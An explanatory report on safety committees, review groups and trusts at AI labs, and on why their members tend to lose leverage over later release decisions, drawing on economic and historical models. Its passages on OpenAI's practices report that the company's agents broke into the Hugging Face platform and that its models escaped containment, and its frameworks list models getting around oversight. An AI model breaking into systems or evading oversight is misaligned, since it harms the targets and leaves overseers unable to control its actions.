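# Internal safety committees and ethics boards at AI labs: why members tend to lose leverage over later decisions

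## What safety bodies do AI labs have, and what can each decide?

An internal safety body at an artificial intelligence company is a group that checks how the company trains, tests and releases its models. The companies that build the most capable models, often called labs, have tried panels of outside experts, review groups of employees, committees of the board of directors and, at Anthropic, a trust that chooses directors. A model that helps people write software or study disease might, if capable enough, also help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid. A safety body brings somebody else's judgement into the decision to release a model, which is otherwise made by the company that earns money from it, usually with competitors close behind.

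Some safety bodies can stop a release, at least on paper, while others write advice that executives may ignore. The company chose to create most of these bodies, so it can often change their members, rewrite their powers or close them.

Most large labs publish a safety framework, the company's own rules for judging dangerous capabilities and the safeguards those capabilities require. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for instance, sets capability thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyberoperations, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI has two overlapping documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* describes its own approach to the most serious risks, and it publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet a California transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

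Frameworks often call for a sign-off, an approval that somebody must give before a model moves to the next stage. Whoever may give or refuse it has formal authority, which is the right to decide, as written in a charter, contract or law. Real authority is effective control over what is decided, and someone without the formal right can easily have it. Suppose a committee has the formal authority to halt any release, but hears about each model a few days before launch, from the executives who want to launch it, and has approved everything so far. The executives probably have most of the real authority.

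Leverage is the ability to change a decision because the decision-maker would lose something by ignoring you. It doesn't require a vote. An engineer with no formal role in a release can have plenty of leverage while the launch depends on her. Even a written veto can give a committee very little if the company could replace its members without anyone outside caring.

### Four kinds of body

Outside advisory panels have the least formal power. Management chooses academics, former officials or campaigners to comment on the company's plans, decides whether to pay them and what to show them, and can disband the panel. Members can make recommendations but can't block the company's plans. Google announced such a panel in 2019 and shut it down a week later, and most members of the panel at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022. An outside body can make binding decisions if the company gives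 it that power. Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a trust, makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, but not about the release of AI models.

An internal review group consists of employees. Managers appoint them, pay them, and can move them to other work. The group usually sees more than anyone else in an oversight role because its members work near the people who run the tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a cross-functional group of company leaders, recommends the level and type of safeguards a model needs. Under the OpenAI framework, the company's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations. One of Google's internal groups can do more than advise. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a forum called Launch Review at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, approves model releases. That authority does not show how readily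 an employee in the forum can refuse a launch that her superiors want.

A committee of the board of directors stands above management in the company's legal structure. The board appoints and removes the committee's members, who normally receive directors' fees and depend heavily on briefings from the executives they oversee. The board also decides which powers to delegate to the committee, and these can change, as they did for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). When OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC in May 2024, its role was to make recommendations to the full board, and chief executive Sam Altman was a member. Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described an independent committee without Altman, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for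 major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

The SSC now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that formally controls OpenAI's business. That business is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware include a promise to put safety and security decisions before financial considerations. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to the committee and described its remit as covering all of OpenAI, including the PBC. Not For Private Gain (2026), which criticises OpenAI's corporate restructuring, expresses doubt about the committee's power in practice,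 writing that it "supposedly" has an effective approval right, including the right to halt releases.

Most board oversight of AI is much looser than this. Microsoft says its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee provides "oversight and guidance" on responsible AI policies and programs. That description does not include a right to stop a particular model.

Another kind of safety body is a trust that appoints company directors, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), the main example. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five financially disinterested members who can select and remove a growing portion of the company's board, ultimately a majority. The company chose the first trustees, and serving trustees choose their successors, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*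 (2023). In July 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and are paid only for their time and service, according to Quartz (2026). Their knowledge of the company's work depends on their information rights and on what the company shares. A trustee who dislikes a planned release can press the board, and the trust can eventually change the board's members, but appointing directors is a slow way to stop an imminent launch.

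### Where in a model's life each body acts

Management makes the first decision about a new model, which is whether to start the training run. Starting the run commits a large amount of computing power and money. Staff reviewers may contribute a forecast, but this doesn't give them a vote on whether to train. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, the company outlines each frontier model's expected capabilities, computing needs and planned uses, then picks a "reference class" of comparable models to track it against.

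Some frameworks place conditions on training already under way, but only for the most dangerous models. OpenAI requires safeguards during development if a model reaches its "Critical" capability threshold, whether or not it plans to release the model. At its "High" threshold, one level down, the stated rule concerns deployment. Meta continues developing a "critical" model only if safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate" or lower. It also restricts access to such a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Under the "commercially practicable" condition, Meta could weigh business considerations even at the highest level of risk.

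Internal reviewers have their best chance to influence a release during testing, when much of the decision is arguably made. At Meta, evaluators usually test a version of the model without its safety measures. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then assign a risk level, which determines what must happen before release. A "moderate" model may be released broadly without specific protections against the framework's catastrophic scenarios, while a "high" one needs protections that Meta has put in place and validated. An argument over the rating can therefore matter more than the final decision on release.

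Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) records nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, or roughly ten every working day. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software then directs them to the requirements that apply. With so many reviews, whoever writes the questions has considerable influence over which products get close scrutiny.

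Next, the company's own staff begin using the model, perhaps to write code or run experiments. Meta notes that loss-of-control risks may arise with similar probability in any type of deployment, including internal use. It promises to assess catastrophic risk from internal use regularly and to give summaries to the relevant authorities where appropriate. Meta would be informing the authorities about a model its staff already use, without needing a body outside management to agree before that use starts. Meta also runs "controlled deployments", in which a limited percentage of product users get the model before everyone else. When a model in such a deployment is likely to be more capable in dangerous areas than earlier ones, Meta makes a preliminary assessment and adds safeguards if the risk has risen materially. It publishes the full report with the wider release.

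More safety bodies have a say at public release than at any other stage. Google's Launch Review forum approves the model, Meta's two officials decide whether to release it, and OpenAI's SSC can delay the launch. For several bodies, this is the only point at which the published rules give them a say over an individual model. A check at release can keep a dangerous product from the public, but it comes too late to affect the training run or to prevent problems while employees were using the model. By then, the company has also spent money on the model and may have promised customers a release date.

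### The bodies in late 2026

Google's arrangements are changing. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, a web page current in March 2026, describes the Responsibility and Safety Council as a longstanding internal review group co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility. The council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles and advises the teams doing the work. Google DeepMind (2025) said in a December post that it also reviews ethics and safety assessments. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, examines risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Google DeepMind (2025) said in an April post that this council makes recommendations on safety measures. The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google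 managers and directors of the parent company, Alphabet, also only makes recommendations.

In August 2026, Google announced that Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, would become the division's senior vice president, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026). Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, closer to the company's lobbying. It also reported that some inside the company feared for the team's independence and its ability to spot risks in new models. The team assesses Google's Gemini models for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*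 (2026), published on the Russian technology site iXBT. Nobody has yet shown that reviews got worse, but a new reporting line can change who sets reviewers' priorities and careers even if every council keeps its written role. It is unclear what the move means for the two safety councils.

Microsoft currently has a Responsible AI Council of corporate vice presidents, which meets quarterly under president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott. Below it, the Office of Responsible AI handles "Sensitive Uses", cases where a product could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. The office handled more than 450 such cases in the year to June 2026.

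It is unclear whether two older Microsoft bodies are still active. The AETHER committee has long advised the company's leadership on AI. ConductAtlas, a third-party tracker of company policies, lists a Microsoft document that still names an Aether Advisory Committee, but this is weak evidence that the committee is active. The Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with OpenAI, reviewed frontier models before their first release. Microsoft described it to the British government in October 2023, in a statement quoted in Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies*, but that statement is no evidence that the board still meets.

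Meta relies more on named officials than on committees. It published its current framework in April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. One passage allows either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk to approve a deployment, ask for more testing or demand more safeguards, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Chief AI Officer also supervises the Director and controls the resources for risk work, so it is doubtful that the Director's refusal would carry independent weight. Employees can report breaches of the framework anonymously, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation, but the reports go to the internal governance function and the same two officials.

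xAI has said the least. Its risk management framework of August 2025 provided for individual "risk owners" responsible for particular hazards, and no committee or trust with a veto over its releases is publicly known.

| Company | Body | Kind | Formal power | Not public, or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Internal group | Recommends safeguards; leadership may reject them | How often leadership has rejected its advice |
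| OpenAI Foundation | Safety and Security Committee | Board committee | Oversees safety across OpenAI; can require a halt to a release | Its deliberations |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trust | Selects and removes directors, ultimately a majority | Its deliberations |
| Google | Launch Review forum | Internal group | Approves model releases | Who sits on it; how often it refuses |
| Google DeepMind | Responsibility and Safety Council | Internal group | Reviews projects and advises teams | Its position since the September move |
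| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council | Internal group | Recommends safety measures | Its position since the September move |
| Google | AGI Futures Council | Managers and Alphabet directors | Recommends to the board and management | Whether anyone acts on its advice |
| Microsoft | Responsible AI Council; Office of Responsible AI | Internal groups | Quarterly oversight; pre-release review and guidance | How often a review ends a project |
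| Microsoft | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Board committee | Oversight and guidance | Whether it has intervened over a model |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Deployment Safety Board | Joint company body | Reviewed frontier models before release, as of 2023 | Whether it still exists |
| Microsoft | AETHER committee | Internal advisory group | Advises leadership | Whether it is still active |
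| Meta | Chief AI Officer; Director of Alignment and Risk | Named officials | Set the risk level; approve deployment | What happens when the two disagree |
| xAI | "Risk owners" (2025 framework) | Named employees | Responsible for particular hazards | Who can stop a release |

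## Why might influence over one decision not carry over to the next?

A safety committee can persuade a lab to delay one release and fail to influence the next, even though its charter hasn't changed. The best explanations come from economists who studied firms and from people who watched governments make bad decisions. AI labs differ from those firms and governments, so the explanations apply only by analogy, though the analogies are fairly close.

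### Knowing enough to refuse

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997). *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* models an organisation as a principal, who has the formal right to choose a project, and an agent, who investigates the options and proposes one. One example in the paper is a board of directors and the managers below it. A board committee that can block a release is in roughly the same position as the board in that example.

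Both sides can spend effort on learning about the options. The principal learns the facts with probability E, and the agent with probability e. A principal who knows the facts picks her own favourite, whatever the agent proposed. A principal who doesn't know them approves the agent's proposal, because a blind choice could easily turn out worse and his favourite usually does her some good too. Her expected payoff is

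E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her effort

where B is what she gains from her own favourite project, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gain she can expect from his. The formal right makes a difference only in the first term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee's E is 0.7 when its members sit in on the testing, and 0.2 two years later, when they get a summary shortly before launch. Its own judgement used to settle seven decisions in ten and now settles two, under the same charter.

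E falls when a superior has many subordinates, because she has less attention for each. It also falls when a decision is urgent. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a product that will soon be obsolete isn't worth a long investigation, because every week of checking is a week of lost profit. They note that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it. Trust also lowers E, because the principal investigates less when she thinks the agent is competent and shares her goals. A first release that goes well can therefore make a committee less able to judge the second.

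A safety committee ought to do better in one respect than the principal in the basic model, where approving the agent's favourite project is never worse for the principal than doing nothing. Releasing a dangerous AI model could be much worse than not releasing it. Aghion and Tirole discuss a variant in which one of the projects would harm the principal. Even an ignorant principal then has some power, because she can withhold approval until the agent discloses enough to rule that project out. A committee that knows little can likewise refuse to sign until it sees the test results. This works only with evidence the committee can check, so a manager's assurance that the tests went fine isn't enough.

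Managers may also respond to a veto by sharing less information. In the model, a subordinate volunteers what he knows only if he expects to do better when his superior makes an informed choice than when he keeps quiet and might get his own way. If their goals differ enough, he keeps quiet. A committee with a veto but no right to information could therefore know less than an advisory panel would.

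For a staff group such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose advice the leadership may reject, the roles reverse, with the executives as the principal and the reviewers as the agent. Reviewers can have considerable real authority without a vote, as long as they know more than the executives and the two groups broadly share the same aims. That authority seems fragile. Aghion and Tirole consider the possibility that superiors get better at monitoring with experience. If they do, then after a few releases the executives will know how the reviewers reach their ratings and feel able to argue with them.

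All this is hard to see from outside. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warn that the count needs correcting for self-censorship, since people stop making proposals they expect superiors to reject. A reviewer who has never been overruled may therefore be very influential or may have stopped asking.

### What a member can't take back

In what economists call the hold-up problem, one party commits itself first and bargains afterwards. As Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) describes it, that party makes an investment that would be worth much less anywhere else, and the other party can then press for better terms because no contract covers every situation that might come up. Oliver Williamson drew attention to the problem in the 1970s and 1980s. UBS cites an example from Oliver Hart, who built on Williamson's work, in which a coal mine would like a power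 plant next door. Any of a large number of power companies could build the plant, but once one has, the competition is over and the mine and that company have to deal with each other.

Contracts have gaps, so somebody must have the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Hart calls this a residual control right in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*. He developed the formal theory with Sanford Grossman in 1986 and later with John Moore. It can be most efficient for one owner to hold all of these rights, or for several owners to split them. At a lab, the company normally holds them. Suppose a charter lets a committee delay any "major release", and the company starts offering a new model to fifty selected customers. Unless the charter settles whether this is a major release, the company will probably decide.

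A prospective committee member can offer a lab her name, expertise and endorsement, and she can withhold all three until she joins. Once the lab announces her appointment, it has much of what it wanted from her, such as reassurance for customers, regulators and nervous recruits. She can resign later, but she can't undo the hiring and fundraising that her name has already helped. This suggests that her bargaining power peaks before she accepts, which would be a reason to settle the terms then.

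Expertise is a partial exception, because the lab keeps the advice an expert has already given but still needs the expert for the next problem. Hart and Moore's 1990 paper separates human assets, meaning people and their skills, from things a firm can own. According to Hart's biography in *The Nobel Prize* (2025), the paper suggests that a firm without significant non-human assets "may be rather flimsy". Labs own computing hardware and model weights, so they aren't flimsy in this sense. Still, a researcher whose daily work the lab needs probably keeps more leverage than a famous outsider whose name the lab has already used in a press release.

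The coal mine example also supports the opposite conclusion, because once the plant is running, the mine depends on it as well. Before a lab announces a professor's appointment, she can decline and the lab can quietly ask someone else without anyone outside knowing. After the announcement, her departure would be news. So a member may well have more leverage in her first month than she had as a candidate. Her later leverage depends on which side would lose more from a break, and the lab's potential loss tends to shrink as it acquires a reputation of its own and other people to vouch for it.

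Economists also dispute the theory. According to VoxEU, nearly all of Hart's recent work ignores residual control rights because of an objection by Eric Maskin and Tirole. Roughly, they argued that people who can foresee what outcomes would be worth to them can write a good contract even if they can't describe the events in advance. This is mildly encouraging for anyone negotiating a safety role, because a charter can include a right to refuse any model above a certain level of risk without predicting what the model will be.

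### Staying quiet to stay useful

After joining, a member can argue or leave. In *Exit and voice*, Hirschman (2008) defines exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication, and notes that people can use both. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he argued that complaints carry more weight when the person making them could leave. Loyalty keeps people arguing when they might otherwise have left, which helps them until management concludes that they will never leave.

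Leaving also has drawbacks for the cause. The people who care most about a problem are often the first to leave over it, and those who remain tend to complain less. A resignation from a safety committee might alert the public but also make the committee easier to deal with. The member doesn't escape the problem by resigning, as a customer does by giving up on a bad make of car, because the member still lives in the world where the lab releases its models. Hirschman observed that people in this position may feel less able to leave as things get worse.

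Hirschman's framework has proved easier to apply than to test. Dowding et al. (2000), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, reviewed thirty years of work on it and called the results "somewhat disappointing" given how perceptive the original idea was. They thought researchers had to separate different kinds of exit, voice and loyalty to get testable predictions. The framework is probably best used for its vocabulary and mechanisms, not for predicting what a given reviewer will do.

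James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House in the early and mid-1960s, asked in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) what had become of the officials who doubted the war. Part of his answer was the "effectiveness" trap. An official's most valuable asset in Washington was a reputation for being effective, and the most ominous thing colleagues could whisper was that he was starting to lose it. So he gave way on the current issue to preserve his influence over later ones, but the same reasoning applied to those too. Thomson saw wealthy senior men with secure reputations keep silent in this way, which suggests that worries about pay and future jobs, though real, can't be the whole explanation.

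Colleagues could also make a dissenter comfortable. George Ball, the under secretary of state, voiced doubts about the war and became the in-house devil's advocate, whom the others asked to speak from time to time. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right and that the others felt they had given him a fair hearing, while the escalation went on. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Drawing on Thomson's account in his own book, Hirschman argued that a dissenter with an official role becomes predictable and gives up his strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest.

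Two more of Thomson's observations apply closely to safety work. As Vietnam became more sensitive, harried senior generalists made the decisions and shut out the specialists. Officials who doubted the policy spent a lot of time reassuring the public, because colleagues thought their doubts would make them best at it. One of Thomson's colleagues spent three quarters of his working days on public relations. Thomson prepared a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* but failed to get a question mark added to its title. A lab could easily use a respected safety adviser in the same way, sending her to talk to journalists and legislators while others decide the release date.

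This is one participant's recollection of one government, and Thomson admits that the situation might have worsened faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner. Giving way once can be sensible, but each concession looks sensible by itself, and the other side keeps track of how often someone gives way.

### A worked example

A small calculation can put these mechanisms together. All the numbers are invented, and the units could be millions of dollars. A committee member asks a lab to delay a release. The lab cares only about its own costs, and grants the delay if

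q × V > C

where q is the chance, in the lab's estimation, that she will resign publicly if it refuses, V is the harm that her resignation would do to the lab, and C is what the delay would cost.

At the first release, q is 0.6, V is 100 and C is 30. The lab's expected loss from refusing the member is qV, or 60, which is more than the 30 it would lose by waiting, so it waits. By the fourth release, q is 0.3, V is 40 and C is 80. The expected loss from refusing her is now only 12, well below the 80 it would lose by waiting, so the lab goes ahead.

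The lab lowered q because it saw her object to the second and third releases, lose both times, and stay on, perhaps for Thomson's reasons. V fell because the lab has already had most of the benefit of her name. Customers now judge the lab by its products, journalists have heard her concerns before, and her approval of earlier models makes a sudden break harder to explain. C rose because the business grew, so a month's delay now holds up more revenue. A competitor is also close behind, and the sales team has promised customers a date.

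Any one of these changes alone would have lost her the delay. With only q changed, the lab's expected loss is 0.3 × 100 = 30, which doesn't exceed the cost of waiting, also 30. With only V changed, the expected loss is 24 against a cost of 30, and with only C changed, it is 60 against 80. Being more convincing about leaving wouldn't help her much either, because even if the lab were certain that she would resign over the fourth release, it would expect to lose 40, half the cost of waiting.

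If she has a veto backed by a penalty, the lab loses 150 when it overrides her, perhaps through a court order or a broken contract, but only if somebody enforces the penalty.

| Release | Expected cost of refusing or overriding her | Cost of delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, resignation threat only | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 30 | Lab delays |
| Fourth, resignation threat only | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | 80 | Lab releases |
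| Fourth, veto enforced with probability 0.6 | 0.6 × 150 = 90 | 80 | Lab delays |
| Fourth, veto enforced with probability 0.5 | 0.5 × 150 = 75 | 80 | Lab releases |

The veto works only if the probability that someone would go to court is above about 0.53, so a modest doubt about that can decide whether it works, even though its wording stays the same. The last two rows leave out her threat to resign. If the lab expected to bear both costs, a veto worth 75 and a resignation threat worth 12 would total 87, just enough to secure the delay, although neither is enough alone.

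### When leverage grows

The example understates the value of experience because it assumes that the member learns nothing and wins no trust over three releases. Real members often learn a lot and become trusted. By the fourth model, she may know which tests are weak and which engineer will answer her candidly. Suppose she finds a fault that would cost the lab an expected 75 in repairs and lawsuits if it released now. Fixing the fault first saves that 75, so the net cost of delay falls from 80 to 5, and even her weak threat of 12 is enough to secure the delay. Her influence here comes mostly from persuasion, which is available to anyone with good evidence if the lab is willing to look at it.

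Repeated dealings can also make a refusal more credible. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who deals with a long series of subordinates and builds a reputation for overruling them only when it matters. She lets minor decisions she disagrees with stand, and in return subordinates keep putting effort into their proposals. When their aims are close enough to hers, being answerable to her can even encourage them to share more with her. Similarly, a committee that approves most models promptly may be taken seriously when it finally objects to one. Until then, outsiders can't easily distinguish it from a committee that would approve anything.

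A lab that overrides a reviewer also loses some of her goodwill. It may need her approval again next quarter, and she will probably ask for more tests and take less on trust. If the lab loses 20 at each of the next four reviews as a result, that adds 80 to the original 12, and the total of 92 is more than the 80 it would save by overriding her. This deterrent disappears if the lab can replace her before the next review, or reclassify the next model so that it doesn't need her approval.

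So leverage can grow from one decision to the next, under conditions that a lab or a member can do something about:

- The lab has to come back for approval, and can't cheaply change who gives it or what requires it.
- The reviewer hears about each model early and can check the evidence herself. Otherwise experience mostly teaches her to trust the people who brief her.
- She can afford to leave, and the lab believes that she would. It helps if she said beforehand what would make her go, since a line she draws in the middle of an argument looks like a bargaining move.
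- People whose opinion costs the lab something, such as customers, regulators or its own researchers, would find out if it overrode her, and would care.
- The penalty for overriding her keeps pace with the value of a release. At an enforcement probability of 0.6, the penalty of 150 deters nothing once a delay costs more than 90, and in the example that cost went from 30 to 80 in three releases.

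## How can a committee lose influence while it still exists?

A company can usually bypass a safety committee without abolishing it. Managers can make the decision before the committee meets, tell it very little, give it only a week for its review, or change the rules it applies. Most of the documented cases come from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, perhaps only because outsiders know more about OpenAI than about other labs.

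### Deciding before the board meets

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. According to Microsoft, the two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one would go to the board before its "first release or downstream deployment". Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models the companies had reviewed this way.

At least one public test of GPT-4 seems to have gone ahead first. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* recounts that Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine in India in November 2022. Users there had already complained about the kind of behaviour that embarrassed the company when it launched Bing Chat more widely in February 2023. Semafor noted that Microsoft didn't initially disclose the Indian test.

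Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that he had heard Microsoft never got the board's approval for the test. He said the board learned of it through reports of Bing acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model, but later acknowledged that Bing had run small tests with an early version of what became GPT-4 and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand.

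A later New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft proceeded without clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The Wall Street Journal separately reported that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of putting a chatbot based on the unreleased model into Bing, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Microsoft has conceded that the review was missing, but the evidence for OpenAI's advice and the board's later inaction comes from press reports and Kokotajlo's account.

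The board had the right to review a "release" or "deployment", and someone could easily regard a small trial as neither. It isn't known whether anyone at Microsoft argued this, but the people using Bing in India were members of the public either way. By the time the board could look at the model, Microsoft had a working product with real users, and a refusal would have meant withdrawing it. Nothing public suggests that Microsoft faced any penalty for skipping the review, which makes the board's leverage look very small.

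### Hearing late, or not at all

Learning about a test from user complaints is an extreme case. More often, members rely on briefings and on what they think to ask for. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives its Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes" and lets it require reports from leadership. This is a real power, but members have to know that something happened before they can ask for a report on it.

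Sometimes a committee lacks information because nobody in the company has collected it. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had not monitored all the training runs and other uses in which models had access to tools. Staff had concentrated on the work they considered riskiest. Even candid briefers could not have told a committee much about the rest.

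Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about earlier failures to contain OpenAI's models. Managers may have withheld the news, failed to grasp its importance, or passed it on to members who thought it minor. Only withholding it would count as filtering, and outsiders can't tell which of the three happened.

### A week to test a model

The best-known dispute about testing time concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. Employees told The Washington Post that July that leaders had set the launch date in advance and pressed the safety team to finish its tests in about a week. One complained that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged the launch was stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said they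 were adequate but the team didn't want to work that way again.

Both sides therefore agree that the testing was rushed but disagree about whether that mattered. No one has shown that the tests missed a catastrophic capability. Still, once leaders have announced a launch date, the burden of proof shifts from the people who want to launch to any tester who wants another week.

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it was releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep up. Every covered model now goes through automated evaluations, and OpenAI sets in advance which scores indicate possible danger. "Deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, are used when the automated results leave doubt, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can ask for one. This seems reasonable, since nobody can run a long biology experiment for every minor update. But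 it makes a short review the default, and the SAG has to ask for anything longer.

Two other provisions make asking harder. The SAG is supposed to "strive" for recommendations that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the SAG, so that the group can't "filibuster". There is a fair argument for this, since a group that could block a launch by never finishing its review would have a veto that nobody had given it. But if the SAG is still waiting for a study on launch day, the company can launch anyway.

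### Two sets of rules at OpenAI

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The new document, it said, applies the relevant parts to OpenAI's legal obligations. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a "watered-down version". The advocates mainly worry that commitments that appear only in the Preparedness Framework depend more on the company's goodwill, because OpenAI faces penalties under California law for breaching the new framework.

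| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Deployments that could plausibly reach a danger threshold, including significant agents used only inside OpenAI | Models released externally; internal use "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight |
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
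| Main risks | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | The same weapons risks plus nuclear and radiological; cyber; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| The SAG's role | Approves threat models, settles doubts about coverage, judges capability levels and safeguards; leadership makes the final decision | Its recommendations inform the written case for accepting a risk, "as available and appropriate"; it may propose changes to the framework |
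| Most dangerous level | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable; no matching rule to halt development |
| Outside testers | OpenAI will use them if it judges deeper testing warranted and they are available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Changing the rules | The SAG reviews changes and makes a recommendation; leadership decides | The legal department oversees changes; material ones go to the SSC and the board of OpenAI's Irish company "for oversight" |

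Calling the newer framework "watered-down" is only partly fair. It sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, and it covers manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. The difference on outside testing is also smaller than the advocates suggest, because under the older commitment OpenAI decides when such testing is warranted.

The criticism is stronger where it concerns the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and internal use. OpenAI's new framework refers readers to an appendix of the old one for details of how the company governs deployments, so the SAG still exists. Under that appendix, OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, members serve one-year terms, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes every final decision. Even the group's advisory duties are vague in the document with legal penalties behind it, and a regulator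 trying to show that OpenAI had bypassed the SAG would probably find little there to rely on.

A committee whose remit begins at external release misses harm done earlier, such as the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has since moved towards earlier checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next. This is a real improvement on a single check at release, but OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and did not explain who chooses which ones.

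### Rereading and rewriting the rules

A company can loosen a rule without editing it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires protection against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it held that extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. In the framework, the words "in conjunction with" appear in the description of the risk but not in the list of required safeguards.

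After a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law, OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the model in question had completed its full governance process and that internal experts, "including from our Safety Advisory Group", had confirmed that it lacked long-range autonomy. The company has also said that it has no definitive way to measure that ability. The advisory group may have been right about the model, but outsiders can't check, and OpenAI was able to use the advisory group's name to defend a reading of the rules that required less of the company.

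OpenAI has also rewritten the framework. Under the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk scored "medium" or below after safeguards were added, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). The 2025 version drops the "low" and "medium" levels and makes release depend on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. Even with these conditions, a competitor's conduct can now weaken a safety reviewer's case at OpenAI.

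It would be a mistake to treat every rewrite as a retreat. An outside critic, ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the 2025 version "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate". He liked its attention to misalignment during internal use and its clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together. His complaint was that OpenAI hadn't stated how confident it must be that the safeguards work. A set of rules can evidently become more sensible and less binding in the same edit. (Anthropic has revised its own policy more than once, with similar arguments about what it gained and lost.)

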